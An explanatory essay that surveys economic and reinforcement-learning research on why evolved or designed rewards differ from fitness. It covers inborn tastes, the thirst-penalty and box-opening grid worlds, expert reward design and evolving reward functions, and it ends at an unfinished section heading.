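The best taste for an action depends on how the animal misjudges the action's value, rather than directly on the value itself. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate taste for courtship. The errors that matter are those at the point of indecision, which can differ from the average error. Suppose the true gain from accepting an option is 0.1 + 0.5δ, where δ is the animal's estimate of that gain. On a typical occasion the animal estimates a gain of 0.6 when the true gain is 0.4, so it is too optimistic. But the true gain is zero when the estimate is −0.2, so an animal with no taste for the option would wrongly refuse whenever its estimate fell between −0.2 and 0. The best taste, y, is therefore 0.2, which pushes an already optimistic animal further towards accepting.

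The less informative the animal's estimates are, the stronger the push should be. If the true gain were 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best y would be 1, equal to the utility of success. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as a real example. People can resist the urge to blink for a few seconds, but it soon becomes too strong, presumably because our ancestors hardly ever had reliable evidence that not blinking was a good idea.

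Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, call this account Gap Theory, because tastes fill the gap between an animal's predictions and the truth. They accept it in general terms but reject a further claim, which they attribute to the economists, that tastes are unrelated to how much actions contribute to fitness. If animals tend to underrate good actions and overrate bad ones, filling the gap will make good actions pleasant and bad ones unpleasant. Korb and Brumley also think that feelings evolved before prediction. Animals then had only feelings to guide them, so pleasure had to accompany fit actions, and prediction evolved on top of that arrangement.

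They tested the idea with simulated creatures that reproduced on a 41-by-41 grid and chose between two actions. When the creatures began by underrating an action, their evolved taste for it averaged 0.84 if tastes started evolving 150 steps before predictions, and 0.40 if the order was reversed. This fits their two-stage history. But the true chances of success stayed fixed throughout each run. Samuelson and Swinkels had already set that case aside as trivial, because selection can then reward the better action. In the runs where predictions did not evolve, the correlations between taste and fitness were also only about 0.01 in size.

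Korb and Brumley overstate their disagreement with Samuelson and Swinkels. Samuelson and Swinkels write that valuable choices will tend to carry large utilities, and they are not surprised by powerful urges to eat or to flee. They claim that value alone does not determine how strong the urge is. Korb and Brumley also object that the model's animal judges only by what it perceives at the moment, whereas evolution would surely make use of memory. A good memory would reduce many errors, and the tastes that correct them would shrink. But the theorem applies to whatever errors remain, and a signal could include what the animal remembers.

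### Why an uneaten steak matters

In the simple model, an animal has one taste for all occasions, although its errors may differ between them. Samuelson and Swinkels compare eating a steak already at hand with going on a hunt that might end in a steak. Game moves around from year to year and hunters can observe this, so a hunter who thinks a trip is too dangerous is often right. The value of food changes much less. Famine may follow even years of plenty, so someone who decides that a meal at hand isn't worth the trouble is often wrong.

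A strong liking for steak would lead people to go on hunts they should avoid, and a weak liking would lead them to pass up meals they should eat. The best solution in the model is a moderate liking combined with displeasure at leaving a visible steak uneaten. Both push towards eating when the steak is on the table, but only the liking applies when the animal has yet to be hunted, so the hunter's own judgement has more influence then.

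One of their numerical examples fits this story. In both situations, accepting leads to success with an average probability of 9/16, and rejecting with a probability of 1/2. The animal sees the first probability exactly but has only a noisy impression of the second. In the hunting case, the probability after accepting ranges from 1/8 to 1, so the animal has many bad hunts to recognise and avoid. With the steak at hand, it ranges only from 3/8 to 3/4, so overruling the animal does little harm. The best push towards accepting is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the steak. Selection can produce both by attaching a reward of 1/8 to eating and a penalty of 1/4 to refusing a visible steak.

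A person built this way can be worse off for having a choice. Someone on a diet may avoid a steakhouse even if they are sure they would order the salad, because seeing the steaks would make the salad less enjoyable. This behaviour, which economists usually treat as irrational, follows from a reward that serves fitness better than any reward that ignores the unchosen option. The argument depends on people having been better at judging hunts than meals, which Samuelson and Swinkels think likely but do not measure.

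They add an informal argument about fear that takes learning into account. Suppose poisonous snakes in a swamp kill one visitor in 1,000 and give the others no warning, while a poisonous mushroom kills two in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier per exposure, but survivors learn to avoid it. Someone who crosses the swamp 1,000 times has only a 37% chance of surviving and learns nothing before the fatal bite. An inborn fear of snakes is therefore more useful than an inborn fear of mushrooms. The same reasoning counts against using survival as a learning signal, since an animal cannot learn from its own death.

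### Combining inherited and personal knowledge

Rayo and Robson start with an individual that makes no errors of reasoning and show that it still needs inborn tastes, because some information never reaches it. In their model, fitness depends on an action x and on an unknown state of the world. Past selection has produced an inherited estimate of the state, s, which reflects lasting facts, for example that fatty food is a vital source of energy. During its life the individual forms its own estimate, t, from local facts such as where the prey is, and the best action depends on both estimates.

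Two other designs would solve the problem perfectly, but Rayo and Robson consider both unrealistic. If individuals were born knowing s, a reward for offspring alone would be enough. People are not born knowing that immune compatibility with a partner affects their children's health, though partners with compatible immune systems do seem to smell better to them. Alternatively, if the reward could respond to everything the individual perceives, it could be 1 for the best action in each circumstance and 0 for any other. That would make the individual an automaton, but an inherited list of best actions could hardly cover every local circumstance.

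In the remaining case, the individual does not know s and its reward cannot depend on t. Rayo and Robson prove that utility can still lead the individual to the best choice if it is the sum of offspring and an inborn taste that depends only on the action and on s. Utility based on offspring alone would not do so, except by coincidence. The proof mainly assumes that more of an action brings diminishing returns and that higher estimates indicate higher states.

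For example, suppose an animal has to decide how much food to store for the winter. The state is the amount that will turn out to be best, and fitness falls with the square of the error:

fitness = −(x − state)²/2

The best estimate from both sources is ws + (1 − w)t, where w is the share of the total precision that the inherited estimate contributes. (Precision is one divided by the variance.) Because of the squared error, the best amount to store equals this combined estimate. An animal that cares only about offspring knows only t, so it stores t. To correct this, selection has to add the taste

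−(w / (2(1 − w))) (x − s)²

which is a dislike of storing amounts far from s. To check that this works, take the slope of expected utility with respect to x and set it to zero:

−(x − t) − (w / (1 − w))(x − s) = 0

Multiplying by −(1 − w) gives (1 − w)(x − t) + w(x − s) = 0, so x = ws + (1 − w)t. The animal therefore makes the best choice without learning s.

Rayo and Robson's slides on the same model give a formula for the required taste that applies whenever fitness is linear in the state. The taste equals w/(1 − w) times the fitness that the action would bring if the state were exactly s. The squared-error case also fits this formula once we drop a term that the animal cannot affect. The animal therefore weighs what seems best by its own estimate against what would have suited its ancestors' world.

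The weight w sets how proximal or distal the animal's reward is. When w is near zero, the animal cares almost entirely about offspring. As w approaches 1, taste dominates, counting for three times as much as offspring at w = 0.75 and nineteen times as much at w = 0.95. Rayo and Robson call 1 − w the individual's autonomy, because the choice moves by 1 − w when the individual's own estimate moves by one. Autonomy in this sense measures behavioural flexibility.

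Rayo and Robson illustrate why precision matters with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, where a hiker worries more about polar bears than about rivers, though the many river crossings add up to the greater danger. There is rarely a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, so inherited information about bears is precise and local information adds little. But whether a river is worth crossing depends on what the hiker sees. An extension of the model explains imitation in a similar way. If a second individual sees the first one's choice, the weight it should put on that choice rises from 0.5 when inherited information is worthless to 0.8 when w is 0.75. They connect this to experiments in which monkeys readily learned to fear snakes by watching a frightened monkey but were much harder to teach to fear flowers. The model fits these observations but did not predict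 them, since the experiments were over 20 years old when Rayo and Robson wrote.

### An inherited taste in a changed world

Suppose the inherited estimate of how much to store is 10 units and carries three quarters of the precision, so s = 10 and w = 0.75. One autumn an animal sees food everywhere and estimates that it needs only 2 units. The best combined estimate is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, which is the amount the animal stores if it has the inborn taste. An animal that cares only about offspring stores 2 and loses (8 − 2)²/2 = 18 units of fitness compared with the best choice.

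Suppose winters become milder, so that an up-to-date inherited estimate would be 4. The best amount to store is then 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. The animal with the taste still stores 8, because its taste has not changed, and loses (8 − 3.5)²/2, or about 10.1. The offspring-only animal still stores 2 and loses about 1.1. The table gives the losses for changes of different sizes, with the animal's own estimate kept at 2.

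| What the inherited estimate should now be | Best amount | Loss with the old taste (stores 8) | Loss with offspring only (stores 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no change) | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 0 |

Suppose the inherited estimate is s, the animal's own estimate is t, and the up-to-date value is s′. The loss is w²(s − s′)²/2 with the old taste and w²(s′ − t)²/2 if the animal cares only about offspring. The old taste is therefore better as long as s′ is closer to s than to t, so a moderate change does not make it useless. Across many animals, whose own estimates vary, the taste does worse on average once the change exceeds the typical gap between an accurate inherited estimate and an individual's own.

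Both losses contain w², so the choice of reward matters most where inherited information was most precise. Tastes became strong because they were reliable guides, and the strongest tastes do the most harm if the world then changes by a given amount.

The animal with the old taste would store too much even if it knew more. If it became certain that the right amount was 3.5, it would still store 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 3.5, or about 8.4, while the offspring-only animal would store exactly 3.5. The first animal inherited its information as a desire, and evidence about winters does not change what it wants. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that a taste is easier to evolve than an explanation, but the drawback is that the animal can't revise a taste in response to evidence, as it could an explanation.

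People can at least reason about their tastes. Samuelson and Swinkels advise treating a strong urge as evidence, because it suggests either that the action was a good idea in our evolutionary past or that people's own information about it was unreliable. A pregnant woman's new dislike of a food may be a reason to avoid it, even if she cannot explain the dislike. But they advise resisting the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter, because the risk of starvation has clearly changed.

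Rayo and Robson claim that their mechanism was optimal only for hunter-gatherers, and accept that it may not be optimal in modern conditions, mainly because of contraception. In the later version of the paper (2013), they say that the strength of a taste depends on how little the individual knows about an outcome's significance, and they use the model to help explain why birth rates fell as countries grew richer.

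### Whether selection finds the best taste

All these calculations compare the best possible tastes, and the models assume that selection produces them. Rayo and Robson let nature choose the utility function directly, as shorthand for a long process of trial and error that they do not model. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) explains that this shorthand requires that utility functions be heritable, that mutation supply enough variety of them, and that the fitness of each not depend on how common the others are. The last condition is doubtful for tastes such as a liking for high status, which not everyone can satisfy at once.

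Schulz also points out that a rational chooser can compare all the options and take the best, whereas selection improves an existing trait by small steps and can stop at a local peak. Samuelson and Swinkels avoid this problem by assuming that success rises steadily as y approaches its best value, so animals can reach that value by liking steak a little more in each generation. There might be more than one peak if an animal's tastes for several foods interact.

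The body also restricts which tastes are possible. Rayo and Robson's ideal taste responds to the action itself, but real tastes can respond only to what the senses detect. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, gives the example of artificial sweeteners, which set off receptors whose function is to respond to digestible sugars. Robson and Samuelson assume that pleasure cannot exceed some maximum and that animals confuse options whose utilities are very close. If a taste has to count nineteen times as much as offspring, little of that range of pleasure is left for offspring, and the animal may miss differences that its own information reveals.

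These objections do not affect all the conclusions equally. Showing that a reward for offspring alone is not the best requires only one better alternative, and in Samuelson and Swinkels's model a small step away from y = 0 is an improvement whenever the animal misjudges close decisions. The assumption of an optimum matters much more for the claim that people's actual tastes were the best available, even in the past, because the models assume that claim rather than test it.

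## Small simulations that compare thousands of reward functions

The animals in the economists' models make only one or two decisions, which keeps the algebra manageable but leaves out most of learning. In 2009 and 2010, Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg studied agents that learn by trial and error over thousands of steps, in worlds small enough for a computer to search long lists of rewards. Their program solved the optimal reward problem for each list by testing every reward on many agents in randomly drawn worlds.

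### A small penalty for thirst

The Hungry-Thirsty world is a six-by-six grid, divided by walls into four rooms with gaps between them. One corner has food and another has water. The program picks these corners at random for each agent, and they stay the same for its life of 75,000 steps. A meal ends the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to its fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at every step, so the agent has about ten steps to reach the food and eat.

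The agents used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a separate value estimate for each action in each situation. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
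|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. It includes a penalty of 0.04 for thirst, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. A fitness-based reward ignores thirst and gives one value when the agent is not hungry and another when it is. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst for much more of their lives, but those agents ate too rarely.

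An agent with a fitness-based reward can still learn to drink, because drinking leads to meals and the estimated value of eating gradually propagates back to drinking. With the thirst penalty, a proximal reward, drinking increases the agent's reward immediately. The penalty works only while it is small compared with the reward for a meal.

### Practising before there is food

In the Boxes world, two corners of the same grid contain boxes, and a closed box contains prey. When the agent opens a box, it has one step to eat before the prey escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards that depended on the agent's hunger and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed.

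In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. No agent could gain any fitness in that time, so a reward could help only by teaching something useful for later. These were the best rewards:

| Agent's situation | Best reward overall | Best fitness-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
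| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

During the first half of its life, the fitness-based agent gets −0.01 at every step, whatever it does. With a discount factor of 0.99, all its value estimates drift towards −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so opening a box looks no better than walking into a wall. Under the best reward, opening a box raises the reward from −0.05 to −0.01 for one step, which is enough for the agent to learn where the boxes are and how to open them. Once food appears, agents with this reward gain fitness at a nearly constant rate, while the fitness-based agents improve only gradually.

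The best reward also gives an extra 0.2 for eating when both boxes are open, which made the agent run back and forth between them. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter, so the agent got more food this way. The fitness-based agents mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. As with water, some rewards went too far, and agents kept both boxes open even longer but had too little time to eat.

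Potential-based shaping would have worked poorly here, because learning eventually erases its effect. Singh and colleagues point out that a shaping bonus for handling boxes would help only if it lasted until the food arrived. Rewarding the agent for opening boxes also helped when the boxes contained food from the start. In that version, the best reward for a half-open box was even higher, at 0.1 or 0.2.

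### A forager that keeps returning to an empty corridor

The Foraging world has three short corridors that connect only at their left ends. A worm sits at the right end of one of them. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the right end of one of the other two corridors. The agent sees a worm only when both are on the same square. The agent plans as far ahead as it needs to, using a model of the world that it builds from experience. The model takes only the agent's current observation into account.

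Singh and colleagues combined a reward for eating with the recency bonus described earlier, which rewards actions the agent has not taken recently in the same situation. They searched only for the best balance between the two. The averages come from 200 lives of 10,000 steps each.

| Reward | Worms eaten per life |
|---|---|
| Eating only (fitness-based) | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent acts at random | 60.5 |
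| Best mix of eating and recency | 408.7 |

The fitness-based agent does so badly because its model is wrong and its reward gives it no reason to correct the model. Suppose it finds its first worm in the top corridor. The model records that entering the last square there led to a worm. The next worm is always somewhere else, so the agent returns to an empty square. After a hundred empty visits, the estimated chance of a worm there falls to about 1%, but it never reaches zero. The model also predicts that any action the agent has never tried will leave the agent where it is, so unexplored squares seem to offer nothing. The agent therefore keeps returning to the top corridor, the only one where no worm can appear until the agent has eaten elsewhere.

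A random agent escapes this trap by chance. The best mix of rewards gives recency almost seven times as much weight as eating. An agent with this mix has a model that is just as wrong, but the recency bonus systematically sends it through the other corridors.

Sorg and colleagues repeated the experiment over 200,000 steps and added an agent that keeps track of which corridors it has checked since its last meal. That agent ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the original agent with its best reward and 0.006 for random behaviour. The best reward therefore gave the original agent about two thirds of the performance it would have had with a proper memory.

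### When foresight makes the bonus unnecessary

Sorg and colleagues also varied an agent's limits directly. They kept the corridors but let the agent see the worm from anywhere, and they restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. From the worst position, an agent must plan eight steps ahead for its plan to reach the worm. They searched for the best mix of eating and recency rewards at each planning depth from zero to nine steps.

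At depth zero the agent acts at random, so no reward helps. At depth eight or more, the reward for eating alone produces the best possible behaviour. At the depths in between, the recency bonus helped a great deal. At some of them, an agent with the best mix of rewards did at least as well as one that planned two steps further ahead with only the reward for eating. A short-sighted planner far from the worm rates all its actions equally and wanders. The bonus makes it search the corridors methodically until the worm is close enough to plan for.

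This result is the clearest support for the idea that internal rewards make up for an agent's limits, because only the limit changes. It also suggests that moderately capable agents have the most to gain from a better reward, since they are able to use it and still need it.

### What the reward supplies and what the agent learns

In each of these worlds, the best reward reflects something that is the same in every life, and the agent learns what differs from one life to the next.

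| World | Same in every life | Different between lives | What the best reward adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry-Thirsty | A thirsty agent cannot eat | Where food and water are | A penalty for thirst |
| Boxes | Food comes from freshly opened boxes | Where the boxes are | A reward for opening boxes |
| Foraging | Worms move, and the agent does not remember where it has looked | The order in which worms appear | A reward for actions not taken recently |

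Robson and Robalino's model has the same division, in which the agent is born with a taste for the right mix of foods but is free to choose where to look for them. In the simulations, the things that stay the same also include the agent's own weaknesses, and the recency bonus helps the forager only because its memory is poor.

A reward that compensates for an agent's weakness can be useful in more than one world. Sorg and colleagues tested this with an agent whose model could not represent certain places correctly. In the Dark Room world, two neighbouring squares look identical to the agent. If it is rewarded only for eating, it keeps entering the dark area and coming out on the same side, expecting to emerge on the other. In the Windy world, a fan blows the agent away from the worm it is trying to eat, and the agent tries to push through although walking around would be faster. They searched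 for a reward that combined a reward for eating with a penalty for places where the agent's predictions fail and a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

| Reward | Worms per step, Dark Room | Worms per step, Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 0.014 | 0.034 |
| Best reward found in Dark Room | 0.090 | 0.078 |
| Best reward found in Windy | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| Agent that always takes the long way round | 0.090 | 0.083 |

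Each reward worked almost as well in the other world as in its own. The two worlds are very similar, so this is modest evidence that a reward found by search can work outside the environment it was chosen for.

### Habituation and comparison

People get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want, and both habits can make them unhappy. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the same kind of search to ask whether these habits might help an agent learn. Their reward is a weighted sum of three parts:

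- the objective reward r, which is 1 at the food and 0 on ordinary squares
- r − Q, where Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took (habituation)
- r − ρ, where ρ is an aspiration level chosen by the designer (comparison)

The agents were Q-learners on a seven-by-seven grid. The table gives the average objective reward over a lifetime with the best settings for each kind of reward.

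| World | Objective only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Each meal moves the agent to a random square (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparing rewards with an aspiration level helps because it steers the agent away from squares it has found empty. If the aspiration level is 0.9, an empty square yields −0.9, and the agent's estimate for it soon drops below zero. Unvisited squares still have an estimate of zero, so the agent tries those next.

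Habituation helps mainly when the food moves. In a simple example with four squares, the food square's value settles at 100 for an agent with only the objective reward. An aspiration level of 0.95 lowers this to 5, and adding habituation lowers it to about 1. When the food moves, the agent has to unlearn this value before it will look elsewhere, and a value of 1 disappears much faster than a value of 100. Rearranging the learning rule shows that giving habituation a weight of w has the same effect as dividing the discount factor by 1 + w and multiplying the learning rate by 1 + w. At w = 1, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes about 0.5. Habituation therefore makes the agent more short-sighted and makes it learn and forget faster.

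Both parts can do harm. If aspirations are too high, the agent gives low values to everything it has tried. On a larger grid, where food was harder to reach, some agents that used comparison alone began to avoid the food, because each meal sent them back to squares they had visited often and now rated very low. Adding habituation prevented this. In a separate task with ten nearly equal options, comparison lowered the reward the agents experienced without improving their choices. Dubey and colleagues liken this to the dissatisfaction people can feel when they have too many similar choices.

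### How much comes from the initial estimates

A reward can change how an agent explores without changing what is worth doing, and a designer could get the same exploration in another way. The agents in these studies start with value estimates close to zero. If ordinary steps have a small negative reward, everything the agent tries soon looks worse than what it has not tried, so it explores. Computer scientists call this *optimistic initialisation*. Singh and colleagues suspected that the simplest fitness-based rewards did so badly because they give zero for ordinary steps and so don't encourage this exploration.

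In Q-learning without separate episodes, subtracting a constant k from every reward has exactly the same effect on the agent's choices as raising all its initial estimates by k/(1 − γ). At each step, the agent moves its estimate Q towards r − k + γQ′, where Q′ is the best estimate for the next situation. If we add k/(1 − γ) to both Q and Q′, the k cancels, because k/(1 − γ) − γk/(1 − γ) = k. This leaves the ordinary learning rule with higher starting values.

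Replacing a simple fitness-based reward with another fitness-based reward therefore has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates. A reward of −0.01 for each ordinary step is equivalent to starting every estimate 1 higher. But initial estimates do not explain the thirst penalty or the reward for opening boxes, because the best rewards overall still beat the best fitness-based rewards, which could already use a negative constant. They do not explain the Foraging result either, because that agent recalculates its plans at every step and behaves identically under all fitness-based rewards.

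The objection is much more serious for comparison. A fixed aspiration level subtracts a constant from every reward, so an agent with an aspiration level of 0.9 and initial estimates of zero makes the same choices as an agent with the plain objective reward and initial estimates of 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison cannot be reduced to optimistic initialisation. For the learning rule they give, this claim can be true only for particular starting values or for aspirations that change during the agent's life. Habituation does not have this problem, because the amount it subtracts varies with the agent's estimates.

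*Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) unintentionally shows how large this effect can be. It repeats the search with 312,130 reward functions in each of two similar worlds and adds a penalty for the agent's belief that it is in pain, which the agent infers from whether its recent rewards were negative. In the world where the food moves, adding a "chronic pain" version of the penalty to the objective reward alone raised agents' average score from 1,587 to 4,143. But in the published settings for chronic pain, negative rewards are equally likely whether or not the agent is in pain, so the agent learns nothing from them and its belief stays at about 0.78 for life. The penalty is therefore constant, and higher initial estimates would have produced the same improvement.

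The "normal pain" signal responds to experience, and it helped in several cases. When the food stayed in place, adding it to the combination of habituation and comparison raised the score from 2,291 to 2,311, a small but real gain.

### Whether a better learner would need these rewards

If a reward helps only because the agent explores badly, a designer could improve the agent instead. Dubey and colleagues tested this with ten slot machines that had different average payouts. They compared their agents with UCB, an established method that favours options whose value is still uncertain.

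| Agent | Total payout in 5,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Objective reward only | 4,384 |
| Comparison with a fixed aspiration level | 4,649 |
| Comparison with a rising aspiration level | 4,796 |
| UCB | 4,876 |

UCB did best, without needing a special reward. But when the payouts changed suddenly halfway through, the agents that made comparisons did better than UCB after the change, because standard UCB is not designed for payouts that change.

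In 2023, Booth, Knox and colleagues reported a broader test in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They returned to the Hungry-Thirsty world, divided the agent's life into episodes of 200 steps, and tried 5,196 reward functions with different settings of Q-learning. To see whether the same rewards did well under different settings, they ranked all the rewards under each setting and compared the rankings. The correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates.

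Some of this disagreement must be noise, since each score averaged only ten runs and many rewards probably performed about equally well. But the extreme cases persisted in 1,000 further runs, from which Booth and colleagues calculated that one reward scored at least 87,000 at a discount factor of 0.8 and at most 20,000 at 0.99.

Changing the whole learning method had similar effects. One experiment tested 107 rewards, with a million steps of training, under two methods: DDQN, which trains a neural network to estimate values, and A2C, which trains a network to choose actions directly. With one of these rewards, the agent spent 232,055 steps without hunger under DDQN and 107 steps under A2C. In 30 new runs the gap narrowed, with averages of roughly 139,000 and 15,000 steps.

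Two of their results weaken the case for a thirst penalty. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward for Q-learning was −0.05 for every hungry step and 0.5 for every other step. This is a fitness-based reward with an optimistic start, and it ignores thirst. The search could have missed a better one, because its list included no thirst penalties between 0 and 0.05, and the original peak was at 0.04. For both A2C and PPO, another method that trains a network to choose actions, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task reward, which gives 1 for a step without hunger and 0 otherwise. These agents also trained for far more than the original 75,000 steps.

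These results are consistent with the theory, in which the best reward depends on both the agent and its environment. But this dependence means we can infer little about other learners from any one search. Sorg and colleagues found one exception in Acrobot, a standard test problem in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line. They varied how finely the agent could distinguish the arm's positions. At every level of detail, the best reward was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1, and it helped at every level except the coarsest.

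### Human experts as designers

Computers can compare thousands of rewards, but people usually try only a few. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 experts, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent in the Hungry-Thirsty world. Participants could choose the learning method, its settings and the reward, and the ten best would receive a $10 bonus.

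All the available methods could learn from the task reward alone, but 97% of the experts added something to it. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the expert's final reward failed the task in at least some layouts. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were far apart.

One participant, working on a smaller, four-by-four grid, set the reward at −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these and 1 for being neither. In the grid's most difficult layout, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and never eat, even though the values seem sensible as a rating of the four conditions. An agent that stays and keeps drinking earns close to 0.5 per step indefinitely. The food is 9 steps away, and the chance of reaching it before thirst returns is only 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

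Booth and colleagues traced such errors to how the experts thought. Most (83%) judged how good each condition was by itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. A search avoids this mistake because it scores each reward function by what the agent does over its life.

The experts also discarded good rewards. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard learning method. One dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because the experts had adjusted their rewards to the particular learner they were using.

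### Features chosen by hand

Singh and colleagues searched many reward functions, but they narrowed the candidates beforehand. They decided that rewards could depend on thirst or on the state of the boxes, and they chose the candidate values after some experience with the Boxes world. They also set the chance of a box closing so that running between the two boxes would be worthwhile. In Foraging, they included the recency bonus because they expected systematic exploration to help. The results show that useful rewards exist among these candidates, but not how difficult it would be to find such rewards without knowing what to look for.

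Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, gave agents four more generic needs, which they could satisfy by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or opening or closing a door or box. Twelve numbers set how much each need mattered, how far an event satisfied it and how fast it returned. The agents learned with PPO and also received a reward for completing the task. One search drew 120 candidate settings at random, and another used its earlier results to choose 120 more.

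On a task that neither search had used, the reward chosen by the second search beat the task reward alone, a novelty bonus and the reward chosen by the random search. But only 4 of 20 agents trained with it had solved the task by the end of training, compared with all 20 agents trained with an older, hand-designed reward that recognised keys and locked doors. Rewarding generic events helped somewhat, but using knowledge of the task helped much more. On a different task, where the hand-designed reward also used generic events, the reward from the second search did better.

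The experiment also shows that when many candidates are compared, one can come first partly by luck. When Metoyer retrained the three finalists of the second search from new random starting points, all three scored lower, and the winner dropped from 0.692 to 0.596. The searches by Singh and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because they averaged over many more lives.

Finally, Metoyer added an action that instantly satisfied all four needs without any penalty. On one of the original tasks, agents trained with the searched reward had averaged a success rate of 0.829 over training. With the new action available, the average fell to 0.136, lower than with the task reward alone. Satisfying the needs could add at most about 0.64 to the reward per episode, so the agents were giving up the task for a small gain. The action did not exist during the search, so the search could not penalize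 reward functions that were vulnerable to it.

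## Simulations that evolve or learn a reward function

Metoyer's agents exploited a shortcut that appeared only after the search for their reward had ended. If the rewards had gone on evolving, selection could have removed the ones that made the shortcut attractive. Several simulations let rewards keep evolving. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parents, with small changes, and learns from it during its life. A reward function becomes more common if the agents that carry it leave more offspring, without any program ranking the reward functions.

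### How learning can hide inherited behaviour

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulation by Ackley and Littman in which each creature inherited two neural networks. An action network chose what the creature did, and an evaluation network, which stayed fixed for life, guided how learning changed the action network. Each creature therefore inherited both a starting behaviour and an internal reward for correcting it. The reward was proximal because it came from the creature's evaluation of its current situation. Ackley and Littman found that populations that both evolved and learned survived more successfully than populations that did only one.

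Learning also changes what selection can act on. Suppose a creature inherits a tendency to eat a mildly poisonous plant that it meets 1,000 times in its life. Without learning, it eats the plant every time. If it also inherits a dislike of the taste and learns to avoid the plant after five bites, selection against the tendency is about 200 times weaker, so the tendency can persist or even spread by chance. Selection preserves the dislike, because the creature's health now depends on it.

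A good instinct can hide a bad reward in the same way. Creatures born avoiding the plant rarely taste it, so a mutation that makes it taste pleasant does little harm until something leads them to try it. A thriving population can therefore carry inborn rewards that would harm it if its behaviour came to depend on them.

### Rewards for eating and moving

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, avoided this complication by letting their agents inherit a reward but no behaviour. Every newborn starts with a random neural network and has to learn everything it does. The agents push themselves around a walled two-dimensional space and eat food by touching it. Eating adds energy, while living and pushing use it up. Agents with more energy are more likely to give birth and less likely to die. The inherited reward at each step is

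w_food × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w_move × (force used)

where a child's two weights are its parent's weights plus random mutations, within limits of −10 and 10. In the first generation both weights are close to zero, so the agents have almost nothing to learn from.

Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, for 300 to 400 generations each. The food weight became positive in every run and mostly exceeded 4. The movement weight became slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, but strongly positive in the other two.

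The positive weights are surprising because they can dominate the agent's reward. An agent that pushes with a force of 50 burns 0.002 units of energy per step, so it needs one item of food, which provides 1 unit of energy, every 500 steps. With a movement weight of 1 and a food weight of 5, it receives a reward of 250 for those 500 steps of pushing and 5 for the food. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for movement gets newborns exploring before they have eaten anything, although it can disrupt adults that already know how to forage.

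The effects of changing the food supply fit this explanation. In one version of the world, the food was in a cluster that moved to another corner whenever the agents had eaten 1,000 items. Movement weights were then mostly negative in all five runs, although food was about as hard to get as before. Aimless movement is a poor way to find a cluster, so a reward for moving helps less. When food was so plentiful that almost any agent could eat enough, neither weight evolved much.

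Selection tuned unimportant rewards much less precisely. Kanagawa and Doya added a food that gave a fifth of the normal energy, and its reward weight evolved to values ranging from negative to positive. In a world with a poisonous food that drained energy, the weight for poison was positive in most runs. The agents survived because their reward for normal food was larger. Evolution can therefore produce a reward function that rewards something harmful, if doing so barely reduces the agent's fitness.

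All these rewards are proximal because the agents' reward function could respond only to eating and moving. We therefore cannot tell from the simulation whether selection would have favoured a reward for energy or offspring. Kanagawa and Doya also kept a separate population in each world and did not move agents between worlds. Their results show how rewards adapt to a world over many generations, but not how well an agent with those rewards copes when its world changes.

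### Parents that revise the reward

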